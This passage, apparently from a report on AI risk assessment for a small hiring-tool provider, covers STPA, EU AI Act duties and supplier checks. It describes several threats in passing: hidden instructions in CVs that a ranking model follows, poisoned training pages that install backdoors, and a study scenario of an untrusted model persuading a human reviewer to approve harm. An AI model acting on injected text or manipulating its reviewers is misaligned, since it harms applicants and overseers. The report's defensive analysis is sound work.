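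Chaiko (2025), who advises cloud providers at the security firm Coalfire, was less enthusiastic about the draft in *FedRAMP 20x Begins to Take Shape*. He found the word "likely" difficult to interpret without examples, and predicted that assessors would fill the gaps with the principles they had followed for more than a decade. He also objected that the phrase "federal information" was so broad that it might include a provider's contract with an agency.

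The 2026 rules largely deal with the second complaint by defining "federal customer data" as what an agency or its users upload, store or otherwise supply, excluding account information and usage data that the provider generates. The first complaint remains, because FedRAMP defines "likely" as "a reasonable degree of probability based on context", which is hardly more precise than the word itself. Schellman's summary of the rules includes resources that "could affect" the data, although the rule says "likely to impact". Many more resources could affect the data than are likely to, so two competent assessors may still draw different scopes.

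The example firm doesn't sell to the US government, but it could borrow the form of the test. The supplier's model would be in scope because it handles every CV. However, a manipulated ranking might not count as harm, because the score isn't data that a customer supplied, and a CV with the wrong score is still confidential, intact and available. The firm would need to substitute its own loss, for example by putting in scope "anything likely to handle CVs or to affect who gets an interview".

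### Evidence from AI and from older systems

Researchers have begun to apply STPA to AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analysed a published scenario in which an AI company uses a language model it doesn't fully trust for internal research and wants to prevent the model from leaking confidential code. Other researchers had already outlined a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) for this scenario.

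Mylius identified several causes that he thinks the safety case should address, including staff who delay a shutdown under commercial pressure and a human reviewer whom the model persuades to approve something harmful. These two causes would probably not appear in a list of technical components.

The study is a demonstration and can't show how much a company would miss without STPA. Mylius worked from a description instead of a system in use, and followed only one of six losses, one of 18 hazards and four unsafe control actions in detail. He acknowledges that the safety case was not meant to be exhaustive and that other systematic methods might find the same causes. He also cites earlier work, including case studies in which Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) traced unsafe control actions to losses in narrower AI systems.

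The best comparison with older methods comes from conventional engineering. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2016) compared STPA with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis (FTA). In FMEA, the analyst asks how each part of a system could fail. In FTA, the analyst starts from an unwanted event and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. The 21 participants, all students, analyzed train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance.

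STPA covered more of the software safety requirements than FTA or FMEA but took longer. The students' ratings of ease of use didn't differ significantly. FMEA also did better than FTA. This weakens the idea that starting from the loss is what matters, because a fault tree starts there too. STPA's advantage may come more from examining commands, feedback and people as well as failures.

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more, using much less time and fewer resources. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* contradicts their claim about time, at least for beginners. FMEA and STPA gave similar results in a separate study of a car's forward collision avoidance system. These comparisons concern safety in conventional systems, so they are only indirect evidence about security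 or learned models.

Mylius argues that the effort can be modest, and cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects that, if caught earlier, would probably not have gone on to cause at least four major incidents. Two people would be a quarter of the example firm's staff, compared with a tiny fraction of Google's.

### Missing losses and unknown likelihoods

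A list of losses depends on who writes it. Founders and clients might list "a client cancels its contract" but forget the rejected applicant, because applicants aren't the firm's customers. Leveson and Thomas recommend identifying everyone with a stake before listing any losses. They also offer a later check. If an unsafe control action doesn't lead to any listed hazard, that suggests a hazard is missing. The check helps, but nobody can prove that a list is complete.

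STPA also doesn't estimate likelihood. The analyst assumes the worst case and keeps an unsafe control action on the list even if a safeguard exists. Mylius defends relying on expert judgement for advanced AI, where data is sparse and the potential harm is severe. But the Government Security Group's scoring method requires a likelihood from 1 to 5, which STPA doesn't provide, and a firm with 30 scenarios has to decide which to address first.

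The firm can first rank scenarios by the losses they lead to, since STPA records those links. It can then roughly judge each scenario's likelihood by how many separate things have to happen. The scenario with the odd phrase requires a dishonest recruiter, a cooperative friend, a careless check and a model that learns the phrase. Hidden text in a CV requires only one dishonest applicant and a model that follows the text, so the firm should probably deal with hidden text first.

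### Where to stop

The scope can also keep growing, because almost anything might contribute to a loss. The ranking depends on the supplier's original training data, which may depend on millions of websites. The recruiter's habit depends on their workload, which depends on how many people the client employs. A small firm needs rules for ending the search:

- **Control:** include what the firm can control or influence, and treat everything else as an environment that may behave badly.
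- **Number of hazards:** combine hazards if there are more than about seven to ten, as Leveson and Thomas suggest.
- **Priority:** analyse the most serious loss first and add others as time allows.
- **Outside services:** record how the firm uses each service and what protects it if the service goes wrong, without trying to analyse the service's internals.
- **Exclusions:** write down each loss the analysis leaves out, and why.
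- **Usefulness:** stop tracing causes when the answer wouldn't change any safeguard.

Under the rule about control, the supplier's updates belong to the environment because the firm can't decide what they contain. But the firm can repeat its tests after an update and suspend automatic invitations until the model passes, so its response belongs inside the system.

The rule about usefulness would save the most work. The firm could spend months reading about how suppliers train models to find out why its own model follows instructions in hidden text, but it would still want a person to approve invitations, whatever it learned.

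### Working from both ends

A team that starts from losses will miss some things. The training file left on an employee's laptop can't affect the ranking once training is over, so an analyst who traces the loss in the worked example won't find it. An asset list would include the file, but probably not a recruiter's habit of ignoring everyone ranked below tenth.

In the small automotive study by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, people did better when they first decided what mattered, which gives some support for combining the two directions. The *data flow based extension of the system theoretic process analysis* adds data flows to STPA-Sec, and its developers report that it identifies more information-related problems in technical detail.

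The firm could begin with two or three losses, work down to scenarios, and then compare the scenarios with its asset list. For each asset that appears in no scenario, it would ask what harm the asset could cause. If there is none, the firm can exclude the asset and give that as the reason. But a thief could publish the hiring decisions stored on the laptop. The founders would call that unacceptable, so they need to add the exposure of applicants' records to their list of losses.

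## Legal duties, suppliers and updates for small providers

If the example firm sells its tool in the European Union (EU), leaving rejected applicants out of its list of losses also becomes a legal problem. Apart from its bans, the AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Hiring is one of the high-risk uses, as Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026) note in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems under the AI Act and Beyond*.

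Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that places an AI system on the market under its own name, even if the system uses another company's model. The firm is therefore the provider of the ranking tool, although it can't inspect the model inside.

A provider can treat a system on the high-risk list as lower-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, according to Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. A tool that decides who gets a job interview is very unlikely to qualify. The European Commission issued draft guidelines on this classification in 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026).

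### What Article 9 requires

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks for as long as the system is in use. In outline, the provider has to:

1. identify the risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights
2. estimate the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as from normal use
3. choose measures that remove or reduce those risks
4. test the system
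5. make sure that the residual risk is acceptable

This assessment is wider than the security methods described earlier because it covers harm to people, whether or not anyone attacks the system. The ten-point regional bias belongs here because it could amount to discrimination. Foreseeable misuse would include a recruiter rejecting everyone below the cut-off without reading their applications, or a client using the scores to choose which employees to dismiss. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) says that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

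The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This resembles the Government Security Group's method of multiplying the two, but Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method for calculating risk in the Commission's documents, from its original impact assessment to its recent guidelines. They favour putting severity first, which would rank the unlikely but critical risk above the almost certain but minor one, although both scored 5 out of 25 earlier.

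"Acceptable" is just as open to interpretation. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. Ziosi and colleagues contrast these figures with advanced AI, where developers mostly set thresholds for a model's capabilities rather than the harm it may cause. They consider such thresholds a poor fit for risks to fundamental rights, which are the main risks of a hiring tool.

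The firm therefore has to set its own limit, such as the three-point regional gap in its earlier scope entry, and will probably also judge for itself whether it has met that limit. The Act requires a provider to carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the requirements, before selling it. Among the listed high-risk uses, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessor, according to the Omnibus, a law amending the Act that was published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which providers choose the calculation that gives them the answer they want. The firm can reduce that temptation by writing down the limit and the reason for it before running any tests.

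### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The provider must also declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the full text.

The fifth paragraph deals with security. The system must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for the following (the right-hand column applies them to the example firm):

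| Named in Article 15(5) | In the firm's tool |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | A recruiter alters past decisions before the firm trains on them |
| Model poisoning, meaning tampering with pre-trained components | Someone tampers with the supplier's model before the firm fine-tunes it |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | An applicant words a CV so that the model misjudges it |
| Confidentiality attacks | Someone gets the model to reveal past applicants' records |
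| Model flaws | The Article doesn't explain this term |

Prompt injection isn't on the list. Hidden text in a CV probably counts as an input designed to make the model err, but a lawyer could object that the applicant isn't "unauthorised", because the firm invites CVs. The better reading is surely that permission to submit a CV doesn't include permission to manipulate the score. A firm shouldn't rely on the objection anyway, because the measures must cover the listed attacks but aren't limited to them.

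Accidents fall mostly under the fourth paragraph, which requires resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) explains that machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both accidents and attacks, because a model's outputs can change unintentionally with or without an attacker. The legal categories therefore don't match the technical ones. If a team assigns the fourth paragraph to its developers and the fifth to its security staff, the two groups may test the same model twice and still miss a failure that each considers the other's job.

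The fourth paragraph also requires providers of systems that continue to learn after they go on sale to remove or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The firm has this problem if it retrains its model on decisions that recruiters made using the model's rankings. It is debatable whether occasional retraining counts as continuing to learn, but it causes the same harm.

Testing for bias may create a new asset to protect. Suppose the firm suspects that the regional gap hides an ethnic one. Data on ethnicity has special legal protection, but the Omnibus allows providers to use it to detect and correct bias if no other data would do. The conditions in the Official Journal of the European Union include strict access controls, a ban on passing the data to other parties, and deletion once the provider has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes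 first. The firm would have to keep the ethnicity labels on its own machines and send only test CVs to the supplier. It would also have the harder task of making sure that the CVs didn't reveal anyone's ethnicity.

### A duty on the whole system

Both paragraphs apply to "high-risk AI systems", and the Act regulates the hiring tool, of which the model is one part. In 2023, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, also read the cybersecurity duty as applying to the whole system.

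One benefit of this reading for the firm is that having a person approve each invitation counts as a safeguard, because it protects the system even though the firm can't repair the model's tendency to follow hidden text. Article 15 mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness.

It also means that the firm can't meet the duty by filing the supplier's security certificate. A secure model can still be part of an insecure tool if the surrounding code puts one employer's records in the same prompt as a stranger's CV. The draft scope excluded the supplier's servers, which is reasonable for deciding who patches them but not for assessing what happens to applicants if the supplier fails to.

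### New dates and relief for small firms

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a summary by a law firm, gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of high-risk uses, which includes employment
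- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices

White & Case notes that the delay gives businesses more time but doesn't materially reduce the work. Waiting for official help would use up most of that time, because the Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the hiring rules apply, to publish a template for monitoring a system after it goes on sale.

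The Omnibus also makes compliance easier for small firms. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text, includes the following:

- **Documentation:** a small firm can describe its system on a simplified form that the Commission has to create.
- **Quality management:** a provider's procedures should be proportionate to its size, and the Commission will explain which parts a small firm can simplify. A firm with "partner" or "linked" enterprises doesn't get the second concession, so the founders should check before selling a large stake to another company.
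- **Testing:** each EU country must take part in at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised environment for testing AI systems before sale, by 2 August 2027.

The smallest companies already had the concession on quality management, and the Omnibus extends it to other small and medium-sized ones, so an eight-person firm may gain little from the extension. None of these measures removes Article 9 or Article 15, so the firm can write a shorter document but still has to assess the same risks.

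### The Cyber Resilience Act

A second EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, requires manufacturers of "products with digital elements" to assess the products' cybersecurity risks. The Omnibus added a sentence to the AI Act to make the link between the two laws easier to find. A high-risk AI system that falls under both laws and meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. An explanatory recital in the Official Journal of the European Union limits this to cases where the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers those requirements.

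One assessment can therefore serve both laws, but only for cybersecurity. The firm would still have to assess accuracy, robustness and everything under Article 9, so it would have to look for the regional bias however good its product-security assessment was. Because the firm runs its tool as an online service and doesn't sell software for clients to install, it should first establish whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers the tool.

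### Where the supplier's responsibility begins

The supplier has its own duties under the AI Act, which regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems that other companies build on them. Article 55 includes cybersecurity requirements for models that pose "systemic risk". The EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and most systems whose provider also made the underlying model. A national authority would normally supervise the firm's tool, because a different company made the model. The official handling the firm's case might therefore have no direct authority over the model that caused the problem.

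Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model for it to make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if they publish them under an open-source licence. Under the Omnibus, breaches of this rule can now lead to fines, as the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text shows.

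This rule is more useful to the firm than anything else in the Act, but it doesn't list the information that is "necessary", and a large supplier will probably offer all its customers the same terms. Article 25(2) gives a better idea of what to ask for. It applies when a company becomes the provider of somebody else's AI system, for example by turning it into a high-risk one. The original provider then has to supply technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Article 25(4) has no such exception, but the firm should still check the supplier's terms for a ban on hiring uses before it builds anything.

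Even with a good agreement, the two companies may disagree about which is responsible for a particular failure. Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management and concluded that there is "no standardised way to enumerate dependencies or interface responsibilities" when an organisation sets its scope. Under existing standards, an organisation identifies its role, such as developer, provider or customer. The firm fits all three because it trained the model, provides the finished tool and is the supplier's customer. Ziosi and colleagues say the lack of guidance creates blind spots where systems join and makes it harder to hold anyone accountable.

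Ziosi and colleagues class this as a challenge to traditional risk management itself, unlike the problem of misuse scenarios, which they attribute to poor implementation. If they are right, following an existing standard more carefully wouldn't solve the firm's problem. Their literature review may have missed methods that companies use privately, and they say their list of problems isn't exhaustive, but a private method wouldn't help an eight-person firm either.

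The lack of a standard matters most when a failure involves both the supplier's model and the firm's own system. If hidden text in a CV produces a false score, the supplier could rightly say that the firm shouldn't have put a stranger's text beside its instructions, and the firm could rightly say that the model shouldn't have followed that text. The agreement should therefore name the parts each company owns and also assign tasks, such as testing for hidden instructions and telling the other company about new attacks.

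### What an AI bill of materials can record

One proposed remedy is an AI bill of materials, a list of what went into an AI system. In guidance on AI supply chains issued with agencies from seven other countries, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) tells organisations to require and maintain one. It also recommends choosing models whose bills of materials list known limitations and the sources of training data.

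The bill for the firm's tool might look like this (the details are illustrative):

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Underlying model | Supplier's general model, version 5.2 |
| Supplier's training data | Public web pages, licensed books |
| Fine-tuning data | January file, 20,000 past decisions from clients |
| Fine-tuned model | Ranking model, version 3 |
| Other software | Search program for past decisions; document reader for CVs |
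| Known limitations | Less accurate on CVs with unusual layouts |

If researchers find a flaw in a document reader, the firm can check the list in a minute to see whether it uses that program. If a client admits that its records were false, the firm can look up which model to retrain. The list would also have included the January training file, which the firm's data-flow diagram omitted.

But a bill of materials identifies a model version without describing its behaviour. The table would show that version 3 marks down CVs from one region only if someone had tested for that and added it under limitations. Describing the training data as "public web pages" would be accurate even if those pages included a few hundred poisoned documents, which can be enough to install a backdoor. The list also omits how the parts work together, including the important fact that the CV and the instructions share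 one prompt.

Checksums have a similar limit. A checksum is a short number computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends using checksums on data and models, but warns that they show only that a copy matches its source, not whether the source was changed before publication. It would be worthwhile for the firm to compute a checksum for its training file. It can't do the same for the model because it never receives the weights, so it has to take the version number on trust.

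### Changes that reopen the assessment

Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment. A change made after the system goes on sale counts as substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements. A change to the purpose for which the provider assessed the system also counts.

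The firm can therefore avoid some reassessments by planning ahead. If its first assessment describes retraining every six months, the kind of records it will use and the tests each new version must pass, routine retraining shouldn't require a reassessment. Planning for a supplier's update is harder because the firm can foresee that an update will come but not what it will contain.

The firm should reopen its security assessment whenever a change could make an earlier test result wrong, even if the change would not count as substantial under the law.

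| Change | What newly enters the scope | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the hosted model | New training data and new behaviour | Probably, if the tool no longer meets the requirements |
| The firm fine-tunes again | The new records and anyone who could have altered them | Probably not, if the firm planned it and the tests pass |
| The firm lets the model search the web | Every page that the search could return | Probably, if the firm hadn't planned it, because strangers gain a new way to influence scores |
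| The firm offers the tool for choosing whom to promote | Clients' existing employees | Yes, if the first assessment covered only recruitment |

The change in the first row is the easiest to miss because replacing a model doesn't change the data-flow diagram. The third row changes the diagram by only one arrow, but the boundary has to expand to cover everything the new tool can reach.

The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to keep a register of approved model versions and to test each new version before using it, especially after fine-tuning, which can shift a model's behaviour. It also points out that testing against reference data is worthless if someone has tampered with that data. The firm's test applicants are therefore an asset, and the firm should store them separately from the past decisions so that nobody trains on them by accident.

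Each version should also meet a fixed limit. Suppose the firm accepts any version whose regional gap is at most two points wider than the last one's. If the gap starts at two points and three updates each add two, every update passes and the gap reaches eight points. With a fixed limit of three points, the firm would have stopped at the first update. Ziosi and colleagues describe the same danger across the AI industry, where companies that compare each model with the previous one or with a competitor's may fail to notice that the overall risk is rising.

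### Tools already on the market

An update can also change the firm's legal duties if it is already selling its tool. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system that went on the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt from most of the AI Act until its design changes significantly. The Act's recitals treat a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so the firm would face that deadline if one of its clients were a local council.

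This exemption could tempt a small firm to leave its tool unchanged, which would be poor security because known weaknesses might not get fixed. The firm may also lose the exemption anyway. The exemption suits a machine whose design stays the same for years, but the firm's supplier can replace the hosted model without asking. Because an exempt tool has had no initial conformity assessment, the firm would find it hard to argue that it had planned for the change in one. It is safer to assume that the high-risk duties will apply from December 2027.

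### What to ask the supplier

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote its guidance for governments and large organisations, which can negotiate contracts and inspect their suppliers. Some of its questions, such as whether a model file contains hidden malware, matter mainly to whoever loads the file, in this case the supplier. The firm needs a shorter list of questions and a plan for what to do if the supplier doesn't reply.

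| Question | If the supplier doesn't answer, assume that | So the firm should |
|---|---|---|
| Which version does the tool use, and how much notice comes before a change? | The model can change on any day | Run a short set of tests every day and suspend invitations if one fails |
| Where did the training data come from, and who checked it for tampering? | Strangers contributed to it, and a backdoor is possible | Have a person approve any action that affects an applicant |
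| Who can copy or change the weights? | A dishonest employee could | Keep test results that would reveal a sudden change in scores |
| Who can read the CVs and training file, where are they stored, and for how long? | The supplier's staff can read them, and the supplier keeps them | Remove names and addresses before sending anything |
| What are the model's known limitations, and how often does it follow hidden instructions? | It will follow some of them | Treat every score as advice |
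| How soon will the supplier report a security incident? | The firm will learn of it from the news | Keep its own logs and a way to switch the tool off |
| What access will the firm get for testing? | Only the access that it already pays for | Build its own set of test applicants |

These assumptions are pessimistic, and a well-run supplier will often do better. The Intel method allows the firm to make a less pessimistic assumption if it has a reason. The firm should write that reason and the date beside the assumption, because the supplier's owners, staff and practices can change.

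Some of the safeguards in the right-hand column, such as daily tests and human approval, are worth having even if the supplier answers every question. If the firm has time to pursue only one answer, it should ask about notice of changes, because a test result is useful only while the firm is still using the model it tested.

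## A worked scope for a small provider

Few companies the size of the example firm question their suppliers about security. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026) covered 2,112 businesses. Only 12% of micro businesses, which have fewer than ten employees, had formally reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers. Among businesses of all sizes that were using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had security practices for it, 38% planned to introduce some within a year and 31% had no plans to.

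Interviewers collected these answers in late 2025, so the figures may have improved since. In the same survey, the person responsible for security in a micro business was usually the chief executive, the owner or another senior manager, and only 3% of micro businesses had someone in an IT role doing it. The founder of such a company therefore needs a scoping method they can carry out in a few days.

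### How small teams think about AI security

For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2021), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European start-ups, nine of them in companies with fewer than 50 employees. Many confused attacks on a model with ordinary computer security. One participant, shown the word "backdoor", thought of malicious Python modules rather than poisoned training data. All 13 people who mentioned a defence named an ordinary one, such as passwords or encryption. Only eight mentioned anything that would make a model harder to attack, and they had often introduced it for another reason. Three, for example, had people checking the system's work but didn't think of this as a defence.

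About half the participants doubted that attackers would have the motive or the ability to attack their models. One, who worked in human resources, had "a hard time imagining" what an attacker might gain. In a later survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever got around their AI systems. One reported that users were spamming a hiring system to improve their job searches.

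About 17% of the practitioners had seen an AI system circumvented, but only five people described an attack on the machine learning itself, and two of those cases may have been accidents. In one of the other three, workers labelling training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the labelling. The example firm should take this case seriously, because recruiters' decisions are its training labels and some recruiters may fear that the tool will replace them.

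Grosse and colleagues found no link between a company's size and either its exposure to attacks or the number of safeguards it had. A survey of 139 people could easily miss a modest link, but the result gives a small firm no reason to think it is too small to be attacked. Companies had more safeguards if someone had already got around their systems, if they expected this to happen, or if they had been using AI for longer.

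Both studies predate the current generation of language models, and newer evidence about small firms is thin. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) found that professionals with a security background worried more about attacks on machine learning, while a machine-learning background made no clear difference. But they surveyed only 12 people, some recruited at a conference in 2023. *Navigating the age of AI* (2026), a study commissioned by the software company Sage, reports that 84% of micro businesses are unprepared for AI-related threats or only taking early steps. Those threats include better phishing emails as well as attacks on a company's own AI, so the figure is weak evidence about firms that sell AI products.

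*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI agents to write code. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often, perhaps because heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. The developers were volunteers and none was approving job interviews, but a firm that plans to rely on human approval of an AI system's actions should expect some of it to be careless.

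### Free methods to start from

The example firm can get most of the conventional part of its scope from free guides. NIST (2024) publishes a quick-start guide for small and medium-sized businesses with modest or no security plans. NIST's draft *Small Business Cybersecurity* (2026) has sample tables for listing and categorizing assets and noting what could happen to each. NIST wrote the draft for businesses with very simple IT and no employees besides their owners, though it also covers what changes when they start hiring. An eight-person firm can copy the tables but shouldn't expect them to cover a fine-tuned model.

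In the UK, the obvious choice is the NCSC's basic method, which the Government Security Group's steps follow. For problems too complex for that method, the same guidance offers a "toolbox" that includes attack trees and scenarios, UKAuthority reports. Few small companies know about this guidance. DSIT and the Home Office found that 13% of micro businesses had heard of the NCSC's guides for small businesses, and one owner asked for "a really simple" guide to what to think about.

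Guidance for people who build AI products is harder to find. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, 2026) reviews several years of studies and lists limited training and a lack of methods suited to daily work among the main obstacles. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a free collection of security resources with a "Start here" section for developers who aren't security experts. Until that collection exists, the firm has to add the AI part of the scope itself.

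### Losses, assets and one diagram

The firm's details and figures from here on are illustrative. The Government Security Group expects security professionals to lead an assessment and advises teams to agree in advance who settles disagreements. The firm has no security professionals, so one founder leads the assessment and has the final say.

The two founders and a recruiter from one of the clients spend two hours agreeing on four losses:

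1. A better-qualified applicant loses an interview to a less qualified one.
2. Someone sees an applicant's information without having a right to.
3. An applicant acts on an invitation that no employer meant to send.
4. A client can't fill a job on time.

The first is the loss from the earlier STPA example. The recruiter suggested the third, because applicants sometimes take a day off work or book a train as soon as an invitation arrives.

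The founder then lists the conventional assets and links each to the losses it could contribute to. The list has only six rows, so the founder doesn't need crown-jewel scores.

| Asset | Losses | First thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Web application and client accounts | 1, 2, 4 | Can one client open another's account? |
| Store of past decisions | 1, 2 | Who can add or edit records? |
| Email account | 2, 3 | Does logging in take more than a password? |
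| Secret key for the supplier's interface | 1, 2, 4 | Who has a copy, and when did the firm last replace it? |
| Copies of the training file | 2 | Can the employee delete the one on the laptop? |
| Test applicants and logs | 1, 2 | Are they separate from the training data? |

These checks are worth making before anything more sophisticated. Only 43% of the micro businesses in the DSIT and Home Office survey required a second proof of identity at login, and an intruder in the email account could cause the third loss without touching the model.

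The firm adds the training route to its existing data-flow diagram. It draws one more trust boundary, between the model and the code that acts on the model's score, and labels the "prompt" arrow with who supplied each part of the text.

### The model and everything that influences it

The firm lists the model in the scope as one unit: "Ranking model, version 3, trained on the January file and used with the March instructions." Below that, it writes what the model must and must not do, and how the firm will check this.

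| Behaviour | Check |
|---|---|
| Must return a whole number from 0 to 100 | Ordinary code examines every answer |
| Must score each CV within 20 points of the score that two recruiters agreed on | 300 test CVs |
| Must keep the average gap between regions to 3 points or less | 300 pairs of CVs |
| Must not return text from anyone's records | The code that accepts only a number enforces this too |
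| Must not change a score because of an instruction in a CV | Known tricks, which prove nothing about new ones |

In its earlier entry, the firm promised that any two equally qualified applicants would score within 3 points of each other. A model that reads free text is unlikely to meet that limit for every pair, so the firm now applies it to the average gap.

Next, the firm records every source of text or data that can influence the model.

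| Source | Who can change it | How it has an effect |
|---|---|---|
| CV | Any applicant | Goes into the prompt |
| Job description | The client's recruiters | Goes into the prompt |
| Retrieved past decisions | Clients, the firm's staff, and past applicants whose CVs are in the records | Go into the prompt |
| Instructions | The firm's programmers | Go into the prompt |
| Document reader | The developers of that software | Decides which text in a CV reaches the prompt |
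| January training file | Clients, and the employee who prepared it | Shapes the weights through fine-tuning |
| Underlying model | The supplier, and strangers whose writing is in its training data | Shapes the weights before fine-tuning |

A founder filling this in from memory would probably forget the past applicants and the document reader, which can pass hidden text to the model.

The list of actions is shorter because the model only produces a number. Code uses the number to sort applicants and send invitations, and recruiters use it to decide whom to reject. Those decisions may later become training data, which the firm also records as an action even though it takes months.

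### Supplier assumptions and triggers

The firm writes down its assumptions about the supplier in the form described earlier. One might read: "5 October: we assume the supplier can replace the model without notice, because it hasn't answered our question. If the version changes, our code stops sending invitations until the tests pass." The firm makes similar entries about who can read the CVs and about a possible backdoor.

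Triggers for reassessment only work if someone notices them. If the supplier's interface returns a version number with each answer, the firm's code can compare it with the approved one. For the firm's own changes, the programmers use their release checklist to check whether new code lets new text reach the model or gives the model's score a new effect. If it does either, they reopen the scope. The whole assessment expires after six months, even if nothing seems to have changed.

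The finished scope fits on one page.

| Part | Entry | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | Unfair loss of an interview; exposure of an applicant's information; unintended invitation; late hiring | 6 |
| Conventional assets | Web application and client accounts; store of past decisions; email account; secret key; copies of the training file; test applicants and logs | 4 |
| Diagram | One page, with the training route and a boundary between the model and the code that acts on its score | 4 |
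| Model | Version 3, January file, March instructions; five required or forbidden behaviours | 4 |
| Sources of influence | CVs; job descriptions; retrieved decisions; instructions; document reader; training file; underlying model | 3 |
| Actions | Scores and sorts applicants; triggers invitations; guides rejections; affects later training data | 3 |
| Supplier assumptions | The model can change without notice; the supplier's staff can read CVs; a backdoor is possible | 5 |
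| Left out, with reasons | The supplier's internal systems, which the firm can't inspect; clients' own recruitment software, which it can't access | 1 |
| Triggers | New model version or training file; new source of text; new action; new use; failed test; security incident; six months | 2 |
| Total | | 32 |

Thirty-two hours is four working days for one person, but the first round of tests takes longer. Two recruiters who each spend three minutes on each of 300 CVs need 30 hours in total, and a programmer might need another ten hours to automate the comparison. After an update, the firm can rerun the same tests in an afternoon.

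### Testing behaviour instead of inspecting parts

The list of behaviours is the model's equivalent of a server's list of approved settings. Two of the five behaviours don't require sampling because ordinary code checks every answer. The firm should use this kind of check wherever it can.

Checking the accuracy of the model's scores requires sampling. The firm draws 300 CVs at random from last year's applicants and removes the names. Two recruiters score each CV separately and resolve any disagreements. The firm decided before testing that a difference of more than 20 points between their agreed score and the model's would count as a failure.

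To measure the regional gap, the firm copies 300 CVs, changes the region on each copy, and compares the two scores in each pair. Suppose the northern copies score 1.5 points lower on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 6 points. The margin of error on the average is then about 1.96 × 6 ÷ √300, or 0.7 points. The true average gap is probably between 0.8 and 2.2 points, which is within the limit of 3.

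This test could still miss regional bias, because changing an address leaves the applicant's university and first employer in place, and those may be what lowers the model's score. The firm should also compare real applicants from the two regions whom the recruiters scored equally. If either comparison shows a gap above 3 points, the firm can stop using that version even if it doesn't know the cause.

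### How much 300 clean tests prove

Suppose the model passes all 300 accuracy tests. If it fails on a proportion *p* of CVs, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 tests, that gives 0.99%. A model that failed on about one CV in a hundred would still have a 5% chance of passing every test. The bound is approximately 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The table applies the bound to 20,000 CVs a year.

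| Tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a year that this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1,900 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 1 |

The true number of failures may be far below the bound, and could be zero, but the firm can't rule out 200 on this evidence. If one of the 300 tests had failed, the bound would rise to about 1.6%, or more than 300 CVs a year.

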